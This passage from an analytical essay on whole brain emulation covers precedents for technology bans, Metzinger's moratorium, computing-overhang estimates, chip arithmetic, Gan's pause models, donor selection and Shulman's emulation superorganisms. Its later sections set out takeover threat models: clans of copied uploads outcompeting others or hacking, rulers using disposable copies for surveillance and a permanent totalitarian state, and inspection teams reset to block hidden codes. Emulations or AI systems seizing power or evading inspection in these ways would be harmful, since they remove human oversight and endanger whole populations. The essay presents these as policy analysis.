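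Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Mirror molecules on their own are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than twenty approved medicines contain at least one mirror-form amino acid. But the techniques for making better medicines are also steps towards a mirror cell. The Straits Times suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. That would be a sensible model for emulation too, since its early steps are part of ordinary medicine.

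Another RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that mirror organisms have to be stopped before the first one is created, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. It recommends open collaboration with China from the start and warns that an agreement limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. So far, though, the campaign has had an easy task, because a mirror bacterium would bring its maker hardly anything except scientific glory, and nobody has had to turn down a fortune or a longer life.

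### Two attempts to study restraint systematically

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a resisted temptation as a technology that some actor might have expected to gain substantially from but did not pursue because it would have harmed others. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to examine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed cases and a longer set of uninvestigated ones, including the genetic engineering of humans.

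Jeffrey Heninger carried out the three case studies. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost perhaps a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. Several countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive, and safety regulation in the United States has raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Drug companies did not test the first Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

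AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points mainly to social norms, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have unusual influence early on. Regulators also lean towards refusal, because they are blamed for approving something that goes wrong and get little credit for approving something good. Restrictions on use can slow development too, because builders learn by building. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper until about 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants and so the opportunities to learn.

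Norms against emulation would help a ban on it, but lost practice would help much less. People get better at building reactors only by building them, whereas the microscopes and chips that emulation needs would improve even under a ban. Norms can also fail suddenly. Geoengineering research was taboo from the 1970s until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

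All three technologies had enormous benefits for society, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the money any one company or government could have kept. This is the weakest point in its evidence. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned more by selling vaccines a month earlier. Emulation is different for at least one group of customers, because people who hoped to survive death as software would expect to receive the whole benefit themselves.

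*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys a wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In an online comment about the project, Maas put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper analysis. They include the Soviet Union's early plan for an internet, radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to design. Maas also notes that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or started ended without a bomb.

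He concludes that the record is better than we would expect from rational self-interest, and better than people at the time often expected. But some of the cases are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but bad batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Accidental delays are also weak evidence about whether a deliberate ban would work. The nuclear programmes are much stronger evidence, because some governments gave up the weapon even though they badly wanted it. Still, restraint only limited the number of countries with the bomb, now nine, and came too late to prevent its invention.

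Maas names several features that seem to have helped in past cases: a long and uncertain path to a working product, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge of the effort, and public aversion. Emulation has the long, uncertain path and might inspire the aversion, but work towards it has plenty of medical uses, and no single institution controls it.

### How emulation compares

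The table's entries are rough judgements. The emulation row describes the next few decades, when scanning a human brain would still be a large industrial project.

| Case | Visibility | Cost | Reward to whoever does it | Substitutes | Does one success spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Low | Large, in medicine and careers | Few | Yes, through published methods |
| Human cloning | Low until many pregnancies fail | Moderate | Small | IVF, donors, adoption | The method could |
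| Edited embryos | Low | Low | Large for a few families | Embryo screening for most | The method could |
| Soviet biological weapons | Low for their size | Very high | Military, and doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Slowly, through people and samples |
| Mirror life | Low | High but falling | Almost none | Mirror molecules made chemically | Yes, because the organism reproduces |
| Human emulation | High for scanning, low for software | Billions of dollars, falling | Doubtful for labour, very large for survival | AI for labour, none for survival | Yes, because files copy |

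A ban on emulation would be easier to enforce for as long as scanning a brain takes thousands of microscopes, because such a project would be expensive and hard to hide. He Jiankui, by contrast, was able to edit human embryos with only a handful of colleagues. But failed emulations could be deleted, which would make them easier to conceal than failed attempts at human cloning, which would lead to miscarriages in hospitals.

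The long-lasting bans covered technologies that few people badly wanted. Cloning offers little that other treatments do not, and mirror life offers almost nothing. Whole brain emulation offers the prospect of survival after death, a far greater benefit than either. Embryo editing is probably the best precedent for this demand, because it too offers a very personal benefit, wanted by a few people who have money and a choice of countries. The ban on it was first broken in less than six years, and customers and investors have since been working to change the law.

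A first successful emulation could undermine a ban more than He Jiankui's experiment undermined the ban on editing embryos. Another doctor who wanted to repeat his experiment would have needed new patients, embryos and a clinic, and would have risked prison. Somebody who obtained a working emulation file would need only computers able to run it, and would not have to scan another brain. The premise that one breach is enough to defeat a ban therefore seems too strong for biology in general, but it fits emulation and mirror life fairly well.

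### Why the record is hard to read

Many unbroken bans are young. By the earlier formula for a constant yearly risk, a ban whose yearly risk h is 3/T has a 5% chance of lasting T years, so 3/T is the highest risk that an unbroken record of T years does not rule out at 95% confidence. For human cloning, with 29 years since Dolly, the limit is about 10% a year, and a ban with that risk would have less than a 1% chance of lasting fifty years. It might be fairer to start counting in 2018, when cloning first worked in monkeys, which raises the limit to about a third. For mirror life the count has not begun. The real risks may be far lower than these limits, but these records are too short to establish that.

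A ban that appears to have held may have been broken in secret. A list of successful bans written in 1978 could easily have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating at the time.

Some abandoned technologies are weak evidence of restraint because they were never attractive. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and missiles could do much of their work. Maas warns, however, that people remember the weapons arms control failed to stop, forget the ones nobody built, and tend to assume that abandoned projects could never have worked. Telling whether a technology was unattractive or was given up despite its appeal requires evidence of what the people in charge believed at the time. Even after detailed case studies, AI Impacts remained unsure how tempted anyone had been.

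Neither study can show how often restraint works, because both were designed to collect examples of it. Measuring that would require a list of every technology that somebody seriously tried to stop, including the ones now in everyday use. The cases do support the claim that restraint can delay a technology for decades, even one that governments want. None of them shows that a ban can hold permanently when the reward for breaking it is as personal as survival.

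### Metzinger's moratorium on conscious software

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz, has made the best-known proposal for a ban that would cover emulation. He objected to building conscious software as early as 2003. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reproduces a passage in which he compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists engineered to have mental disabilities and who have no representative on any ethics committee.

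Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", his term for research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He starts from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. He argues that conscious software could add to it enormously and irreversibly, because such minds might one day far outnumber people. Without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, nobody can calculate the risk.

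Metzinger's proposed ban is mainly meant to gain time. He wants researchers to spend the years until 2050 finding out what suffering is and which systems could experience it. Depending on what they learn, governments could lift the ban early, narrow it or extend it. He allows that the right number of conscious machines may be zero, so the ban could become permanent.

He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it. The research could also teach malicious people how to cause suffering more efficiently, a point he credits to the philosopher Magnus Vinding. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), a policy paper that discusses the moratorium, raises further questions that it does not try to settle: when the ban should begin, how long it should last, what exactly it should cover, and which discoveries would justify ending or extending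 it.

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument for a moratorium unsound because it rests on a category error. According to Salazar's review of the paper, the objection is that Metzinger assumes conscious AI would be cognitively equivalent to human beings, which is far from reality. This objection may be reasonable for chatbots and robots, but it fails for emulation because a faithful emulation would be cognitively equivalent to the person it copied. A critic could still deny that software can be conscious, but would need a separate argument.

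Sandberg has similar worries but draws a different conclusion. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, he suggested assuming that any emulated system might have the same mental processes as its original and treating it accordingly, for example by giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. He thought researchers could develop emulation ethically if they took such precautions, whereas Metzinger would want them to understand suffering first.

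Under Schons's optimistic forecast, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s, so a ban that ended in 2050 would barely delay it directly. The ban would have a larger effect on animal emulation. Metzinger's concern extends to any being that can suffer, so the ban would very probably cover a convincing mouse emulation, which Schons hopes for in the 2030s. Without a mouse emulation to learn from, human emulation could slip well past 2050. Scanning dead tissue and measuring cells would not risk creating a conscious program, so laboratories could continue both while computers improved. Whoever ran the first emulation after the ban would then have decades of stored scans and much faster machines.

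## How much computing power is waiting when emulation arrives

A ban on emulation would not stop companies from making chips, so the longer it lasted, the more copies the world could run on the day somebody succeeded. Computing power that already exists when a new kind of software first works is usually called a computing overhang. This overhang is the main reason to think a later emulation would be more dangerous.

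### Why slow computers would make the change gradual

Eckersley and Sandberg expect slower processors to soften the impact of emulation. If scientists finish the scanner and the cell models while computers are still too weak, the first emulation has to wait for a big enough machine, and it may fill the largest computer in the world and still run more slowly than a living person. Each additional emulation needs another machine, so the population can grow only as fast as factories make chips, and governments and workers would have years to get used to a few emulations before dealing with many. If the cell models come last, the machines are already in data centres, and whoever owns the first working file could copy it onto thousands of them within days.

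Hanson takes a similar view in a blog post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*. He thinks civilisation will be especially vulnerable to collapse or a central power grab during the transition. He argues that the transition would be least disruptive if computing power were the last of the three technologies to mature, and most disruptive if cell modelling were. He gives this point the most weight of his seven considerations. He therefore wants to hurry cell models most and scanning somewhat less, and he weakly favours delaying computing.

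Hanson does not say why he puts scanning in the middle. Scanning would also leave an overhang if it came last, so his reason is probably how much warning people would get. Anyone can follow the price and speed of microscopes and guess when a human scan will be affordable, but a missing rule about how synapses change might turn up in one laboratory in one year.

The order in which the technologies arrive also determines whether a ban adds to the overhang. If computing is going to be ten years behind scanning and cell models, a ban that delays cell models by eight years changes nothing, because the finished models would have gone unused anyway. A ban that leaves the chip industry alone postpones emulation only if it makes another technology arrive after computing, or further delays one that was already going to. Chips accumulate during that postponement, so a ban of this kind that works will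 add to the overhang.

### Where the figure of 20,000 chips comes from

The size of an overhang depends on how much computing power one emulation needs. The middle of the range given earlier is 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and a program that updates all of them 10,000 times per second of simulated time. Each synapse takes about eight operations per update, or 80,000 a second. The whole brain then takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 can do about 67 trillion of these irregular operations a second, far fewer than its peak for the regular matrix arithmetic used in AI. Simple division gives 209,000 chips. Including the slower changes that let a brain learn would roughly double the number of operations.

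Most of that arithmetic is wasted. Cortical neurons fire one to five times a second on average, so at least 99.9% of the updates to a synapse occur when no signal has arrived. A better program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how its state had changed since the last one. At one signal a second, each synapse would need about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, perhaps ten- to fiftyfold, because the neurons still need constant updating and the chips lose time fetching scattered data and sending signals to one another. Storing numbers less precisely also doubles the speed. With these savings, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, including what learning requires.

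Memory requirements are harder to reduce. A computer has to keep the state of every synapse in memory, even when the synapse is inactive, which takes about 3.5 petabytes if the emulation is to learn. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the data alone would fill more than 40,000 of them. The figure of 20,000 assumes that programmers can delete the weakest synapses to cut the total to about two petabytes. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation still works after such pruning, let alone whether the person would be the same.

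The same design limits speed, because all the chips have to finish one update and exchange signals before any can start the next. At normal human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each update. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate them. At five times human speed, each update has to fit in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times, it has to fit in 10, which is less than the calculation alone takes. More chips would shorten the calculation but raise the cost of each emulation, and at a hundred times human speed, the 1 microsecond available is about as long as one trip across the network. These limits come from present chips and cables, so later emulations could well be faster as well as more numerous.

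### A worked example

The research institute Epoch AI keeps the best public count of AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a count that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. The number added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing but cannot yet distinguish them from chance. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate, so the example below uses that figure.

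Suppose the first emulation had been ready in January 2026 and every AI chip in the world had run copies of it. Dividing 15 million by 20,000 gives 750 emulations at human speed. At five times human speed, they could do the work of 3,750 people, about as many as a large research laboratory employs. After t years of growth, the number would be 750 × 2.5^t. A five-year delay would raise the starting number almost a hundredfold, to about 73,000.

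The table extends the example to longer delays and adds a slower case, in which the stock doubles every two years. In the table, the transition is complete when there are 3 billion emulations, somewhat fewer than the number of people who now have jobs.

| First emulation | Copies at the start, chips growing 2.5-fold a year | Years from then to 3 billion | Copies at the start, chips doubling every two years | Years from then to 3 billion |
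|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 750 | 16.6 | 750 | 44 |
| 5 years later | 73,000 | 11.6 | 4,200 | 39 |
| 10 years later | 7.2 million | 6.6 | 24,000 | 34 |
| 15 years later | 700 million | 1.6 | 136,000 | 29 |

Each year of delay shortens the transition by a year, whichever growth rate is right, because the date on which the world has enough chips for 3 billion emulations depends only on the chip industry. In the faster case, that date is 2042 in every row. The emulation population grows at the same rate after a delay, but the delay removes the early years, when there would have been only a few hundred or a few thousand emulations and a government could still have learned from its mistakes with them.

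A year's delay shortens the transition by exactly one year only if the chip industry grows at the same pace with or without emulations. If emulations turned out to be very useful, their owners would order more chips, and the transition would be quicker whenever it began. A year's delay would then shorten it by less than a year.

### How far to trust the example

The electricity required makes it hard to believe that the fast case could continue for long. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts. At that efficiency, one emulation would draw about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. Three billion emulations would need more than ten thousand times all the electricity the world now generates. Chips will become more efficient, but if their efficiency doubled every two years, an improvement that large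 would take about 27 years. At that rate, the transition could not be complete by 2042, so the slower columns of the table are probably a better guide to the long run.

Slower growth weakens the argument but doesn't eliminate it. If chip performance doubled only every two years until 2048, around Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, there would still be enough computing power to run about 1.5 million copies on the first day. A further ten-year delay would multiply that number by 32.

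The assumption that every chip runs emulations is false. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they have other uses for it. If emulations got 1% of the chips, their number would have started at seven in January 2026. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, cutting the share to 1% has about the same effect as moving arrival five years earlier. The smaller share would therefore make the early stage gentler than the table suggests.

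But the other 99% of the chips would still exist, and their owners could switch them to emulations by loading different software. The population could then rise a hundredfold in weeks, rather than the five years it would take through manufacturing alone. Most owners would have little reason to switch, because running emulations for ordinary work would cost far more than using AI, but somebody trying to seize power might not care about the cost. They could start with a single building. Epoch AI lists one data centre that had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, enough to run fifteen emulations. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

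The computing power needed for one emulation is even less certain than the supply of chips. A tenfold error in the estimate shifts every date by two and a half years in the fast case and by nearly seven in the slow case. If an emulation needed only 200 chips, the world's AI chips in January 2026 could already have run 75,000 of them. If it needed a thousand times more computing power than estimated, those same chips could not have run one. Neither possibility is extreme, since the 2008 roadmap's estimates span fifteen orders of magnitude. If the requirement is that high, sufficient computing power may well be the last prerequisite to arrive, and a moderate delay to brain research would not cause this kind of harm.

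Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents based on how fast they calculate, but the number of chips an emulation needs depends on memory. If future chips gain speed faster than memory, the number of emulations they can run will grow more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents.

### Which technology is likely to come last

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how likely the computing power, scanning and neuroscience for emulation were to arrive in each possible order. He simulated 100,000 futures, drawing each uncertain quantity at random. The level of biological detail an emulation needs varied around fairly detailed models of electrical activity, and the money available for the computer varied from a million to a billion dollars. For the price of computing, he fitted curves to historical data and let them flatten out as computing approached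 physical limits. Serious work on scanning a whole brain began within the following thirty years and took about a decade to succeed. The neuroscience started at the same time, but he gave its duration a much wider spread because nobody knows what kind of problem it will turn out to be.

In a fifth of these futures, computers never became good enough. In the rest, the median arrival date of the first emulation was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

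These shares depend heavily on the data. When Sandberg used the economist William Nordhaus's older figures on the cost of computing, neuroscience came last in 51% of cases, computing in 32% and scanning in 17%. When he assumed steady exponential growth with no physical limit, computing generally came last and the median date moved to 2115, because his exponential curve followed the long historical trend and left out the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg says that in many ways the model only combines his own guesses and that readers should treat it with great caution.

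The model is more useful for showing how much it matters whether computing, scanning or neuroscience comes last. Sandberg measured what he calls overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing could run on the day the first one worked. He chose that amount because an emulation would begin to compete with a human worker at roughly that price. When computing comes last, overshoot is at most one and can be as low as a thousandth, since the first emulation may have used up a billion-dollar budget. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, overshoot has no such ceiling. The most typical results are below a thousand, but a quarter of all results reach several billion and a tenth reach 10^16. The largest occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

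The order with the largest overhang also gives the least warning, which supports Hanson's ranking. If computing comes last, people will see working emulations of mice and other small animals and will know that a human one needs only a bigger computer. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come after decades in which the public has concluded that the field is going nowhere.

Sandberg's model complicates the idea that sooner is safer. Emulation tends to arrive early in the futures where neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met, partly because he assumed that research would start within thirty years. It arrives later in the futures limited by computing, because there the brain is hard to simulate. An early emulation could therefore come with a large overhang, since it might mean that brains are easy to simulate and that the world's computers could already run a great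 many. Eckersley and Sandberg's claim still holds for a given difficulty of simulation and a given computer industry, because waiting can only add chips.

Since 2014, it has become more likely that neuroscience will be the last requirement for emulation to be met. Twenty thousand H100s at about $25,000 each cost about half a billion dollars, which is within the range of budgets Sandberg allowed for. If the estimate of 20,000 chips is roughly right, there is already enough computing power, while cell models are decades away. The gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg preferred would have required the neuroscience to be ready before the computers were. It is probably too late for that, unless emulation needs a far more detailed simulation than the current estimate allows. The overhang would still be smaller if emulation arrived earlier, but there would be some overhang whenever it arrived.

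Scanning could also be the last step, because it needs thousands of microscopes. That would limit how many different people could be emulated in the first years, but the number of emulations could still jump, because copies from one scan could fill every available machine. The main advantage of this order is that such a conspicuous project would give warning.

### Bostrom's case against abundant hardware

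In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks faster progress in hardware is, on balance, bad for the world. His main concern is AI, but several of his points apply to emulation. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 27*, part of her online reading group on the book. More hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers use brute force where they lack understanding. A larger overhang would give everyone else less opportunity to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap computing would also let small projects compete, and he expects them to care less about safety.

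Small projects are a concern for emulation too. An emulation that needs a whole data centre will have a large company or a government behind it, and there are few enough of those to watch. If the same program needed only a few racks of machines, a criminal group could run it. Abundant computing power might also change which technology comes last. Scientists could simulate the molecules inside synapses instead of working out which ones matter. Cell models could then arrive sooner, which would limit the overhang that abundant computing creates.

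Bostrom does see one advantage in a large overhang. A sudden transition makes it more likely that a single authority ends up in control, which he thinks could avoid the dangers of a contest among many powers. Hanson counts a central power grab, which is almost the same outcome, among the worst things that could happen. People who agree about the size of the overhang can therefore disagree about whether it is bad.

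Slowing the chip industry would have drawbacks. Computers made the internet possible, but Bostrom suggests that present hardware may already be good enough for most of what helps people communicate and deliberate. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace also reports, points out that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have said the same of their own machines, and would have been wrong. Her objection counts against Hanson's weak preference for delaying computing, but not against speeding up work on cell models.

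Bostrom also considers whether emulation would bring a slower transition than AI. Emulations might run less efficiently and so leave less spare hardware, or they might be no cleverer than people, only faster and more numerous. He is not sure that either reason is enough. Grace is more doubtful, and says there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation. The reason is probably that half an emulation is not half as useful as a whole one. A slightly better chatbot is worth slightly more than the last, so people can see and sell each improvement in AI. But an emulated brain that has a seizure after ten seconds is worth almost nothing as a worker, and the version that fixes the fault might be worth as much as a person. If so, the start could be abrupt even if computers were only just powerful enough to run emulations, though their limited power would still restrict how many copies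 followed.

### A model of pauses while computers improve

The closest thing to a formal treatment of the problem concerns AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a developer that temporarily stops improving its AI while its stock of chips keeps growing. In the worked example, the stock doubles every six months, but the developer's research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

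Gan's catch-up equation gives the date of each advance after a pause. Let t0 be the month in which the developer would have reached a given level of capability without the pause, and t1 the month in which it reaches that level with the pause. Then exp(γ·t1) = exp(γ·t0) + C, where γ is the growth rate of research capacity and C is the research missed during the pause. If capacity doubles yearly and a twelve-month pause comes at the very start, the equation becomes 2^(t1/12) = 2^(t0/12) + 1. A developer who would have finished in month 18 now finishes in month 23, only about five months late. It also passes through every later level faster than it would have without the pause, so the second half of the climb takes a little over two months instead of about three.

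In Gan's model, whether a pause is dangerous depends on when it begins. State risk builds up for every month that a developer keeps an AI of a given capability in use, and step risk comes from each advance to a stronger one. Even if it produces no useful safety research, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, from an assumed 75%, because the developer spends the extra time with a fairly harmless AI and then moves quickly through the more dangerous ones. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13, because the developer then spends the year with an AI that is already dangerous.

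In Gan's model, catching up rapidly after an early pause makes people safer, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg treat rapid change as the problem. The difference arises because Gan assumes that an advance carries the same total step risk however quickly it happens. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add danger if the risk rose more than in proportion to speed.

If the number of emulations grew 2.5-fold a year, going from a thousand to a million would take seven and a half years. With a large overhang of unused computing power, it could take a week. The faster change would almost certainly do more harm to employment and to the balance of power between states, because laws, wages and alliances take years to adjust. Theft of emulations depends less on speed, because it can happen whenever valuable files are poorly secured. A long period with a few badly protected emulations might produce as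 many thefts as a short period with many. The case for a gradual start is therefore strongest for economic and political dangers, and much weaker for crimes against the emulations themselves.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), considers two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. The leader worries that the other country, which is six months behind, will secretly continue. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need twelve months to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips and the target would not have moved. The leader therefore has less time to discover cheating and respond as the pause goes on, and must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers rest on assumed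 payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so only the direction of the effect applies to other cases.

A treaty against emulation would be under similar pressure, though for a different reason. In Gan's models, more computing power speeds up research. More chips would do little to speed up most emulation research, which depends on tissue, microscopes and living cells, but they would shorten the time between a working emulation file and a large population of emulations. In January 2026, a defector with 1% of the world's AI chips could have run seven emulations, and inspectors who found out might have had years to react before there were many more. After ten more years of 2.5-fold growth a year, the same 1% share would run about 70,000 from the first week.

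## Who the first emulations are and who controls them

Chips limit how many emulations can run on the first day, and the available scans determine whose minds they copy. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that emulation may be safer if scientists scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They are less confident of this than of their view about slow processors, and say it depends more on the scenario.

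### Many scans or one donor

How many people can be emulated at first depends on which technology is finished last. If laboratories have already scanned a thousand people when somebody works out the last missing rule for how synapses change, anyone with the scans and enough chips can emulate all thousand, because the rule is much the same in everyone. If the cell models are ready before the first human scan, only one person can be emulated when that scan is finished. Preparing, slicing and scanning another brain takes months, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, and until somebody does it, every emulation is a copy of the same donor.

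All those copies would start with the donor's loyalties, grudges and blind spots. A lie that fooled one would probably fool the rest, and the whole population would trust anyone the donor trusted. Emulations of a thousand people from different countries would disagree with one another, and some would probably refuse to help seize power, or would warn somebody. This is presumably why Eckersley and Sandberg consider a larger initial population safer.

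Cost favours copying a single donor. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a thought experiment about copying emulated people, points out that scanning one brain and copying the result N times would probably take far fewer resources than scanning N brains. If a scan costs close to the $4 billion estimated earlier, nobody will pay for a thousand of them just to have a more varied workforce. A varied population is realistic only if scanning becomes much cheaper and people pay for the scans for some other reason, such as medical research, while they wait for cell models. Preserved brains would not solve the problem, because a plant that scanned one brain a year would need a thousand years to scan a thousand of them.

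Even a thousand scans would not guarantee a thousand different emulations, because the owner of a data centre could fill it with copies of whichever person was most useful. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon warned that clans descended from a single upload could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. A large archive might even help somebody who wanted to create such a clan. If one donor in 500 had the right mix of talent and obedience, an archive of a thousand would have about an 86% chance of containing at least one such person. The number of scans therefore matters less than the number of independent organisations holding them. The law on who owns a brain scan is unsettled, and Gizmodo, reporting Sandberg's views, mentions ownership disputes as a likely problem.

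The claim about scanning is also in tension with the claim about slow processors. Scans can accumulate only if cell models arrive after scanning. If computers are already powerful enough, chips accumulate during that wait too, and the public gets little warning. We could have both a varied population and a gradual start only if computing came last, which now looks unlikely. A gradual start seems safer than a varied population, because it helps whoever the donors are, while variety helps only if the scans have many owners.

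### Which ban leads to which world

A ban could produce either situation, depending on what it stopped.

| What the ban stops | What accumulates meanwhile | Who the first emulations would probably be |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning whole human brains | Cell models, chips, preserved brains | Copies of one donor |
| Research on cell models | Human scans made for medicine, chips | Copies of many donors, if scanning is cheap |
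| Running a model of a human brain | Scans, cell measurements, chips | Copies of many donors, if scanning is cheap |

A broad ban on emulation would hold back scanning more than research on neurons, which would make it more likely that the first emulations all come from a single donor. A ban with a narrow medical exemption might have the same effect. If regulators allowed scientists to map one or two human brains for research, anyone who later obtained working cell models could emulate only those people, who might not have agreed to it.

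People who accept Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning but still want some restriction should prefer restricting the running of human emulations to restricting scanning. But allowing scanning creates a risk that scans will be stolen, as discussed below.

### Choosing the donor

If there is only one donor, someone has to choose that person. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves", because they think an emulation would inevitably become far more intelligent than any human. They offer little support for this, and an emulation that needed 20,000 chips just to think at human speed could not improve itself without many more. The first donor's character would still matter a lot if the donor were copied thousands of times.

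They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is a competent researcher, dislikes conflict, has long been satisfied with life, and values fairness and kindness more than power or tradition. They advise against a popular vote and prefer a process like NASA's selection of its first astronauts, with a long training period in which the scientists get to know the candidates and the candidates have time to back out. They would bar the project's staff and their relatives, as the Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from giving DNA, because colleagues might feel pressured to volunteer.

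Feygin and colleagues worry that opponents of artificial life might attack the donor and that the donor might come to regret the decision. Both worries assume that the donor is still alive, but the scanning methods closest to working destroy the brain, so a healthy 35-year-old volunteer would have to agree to die. The realistic candidates are people who are already dying, people unusually willing to risk their lives, and perhaps officers whose government has told them to volunteer. Each of these groups probably contains few contented people who dislike conflict.

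The choice of whom to emulate would also depend on who ran the project. An international committee might look for someone kind, while a general would look for someone who follows orders. Feygin and colleagues expect militaries to use emulations, and think this would make wars bloodier and more secretive.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Copying emulations makes possible a loyalty that people rarely show. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are each willing to die for the group's shared aims. *Superorganism*, a reference entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, also applies the word to collections of many separate scans, so the members need not all be copies of one person.

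Such a group would get more work out of its chips. Its managers could save a copy of a worker who is rested, focused and familiar with a task, then run a new copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The managers could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the others. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, whereas an ordinary person would object and might try to escape.

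Some people might consent to deletion because they believe they would survive as a copy. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He concedes that the question was about a person's successor, not a sibling copy that goes on living. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. A few such people would be enough, because they could be copied many times. Shulman expects groups of these copies to displace emulations that cared about their own survival in a competitive market where wages fall to the cost of renting a computer.

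That economic argument looks weaker than it did in 2010, because AI may do ordinary work too cheaply for emulations ever to compete. The political argument still holds because it depends on trust. A ruler could copy one tested official to fill an army, a civil service and a police force, and replace every copy after a short period of work, before its opinions had time to change. Shulman imagines one police emulation for every other resident. He says this could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a democratic constitution, but could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

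The timing of emulation would determine how soon a ruler could use copies to watch a population. All the world's AI chips in January 2026 could have run about 750 copies, enough to watch a large village. If computing capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, the chips could run about 7 million copies, more than one for each resident of Denmark.

Shulman also describes a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own lives would consider that a disaster, but he argues that for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than routine deletion, because it could replace the dead as it built new hardware. The argument depends on rebuilding the hardware quickly. Shulman assumes an economy that doubles every few weeks, in which a surviving tenth could recover in a few months. If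 the number of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, recovery would take two and a half years with the factories intact, and longer after a nuclear exchange, which would damage them.

He thinks the same technology could help rival states keep a treaty. Each state would supply copies of an official it trusted, and joint teams of these copies would inspect everything. The teams could send only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes. Their operators would regularly reset them to a saved state so that they could not carry home military secrets. Such inspections might one day help enforce limits on emulation experiments, but they could not help enforce a ban on building the first emulation, because the inspectors would be emulations.

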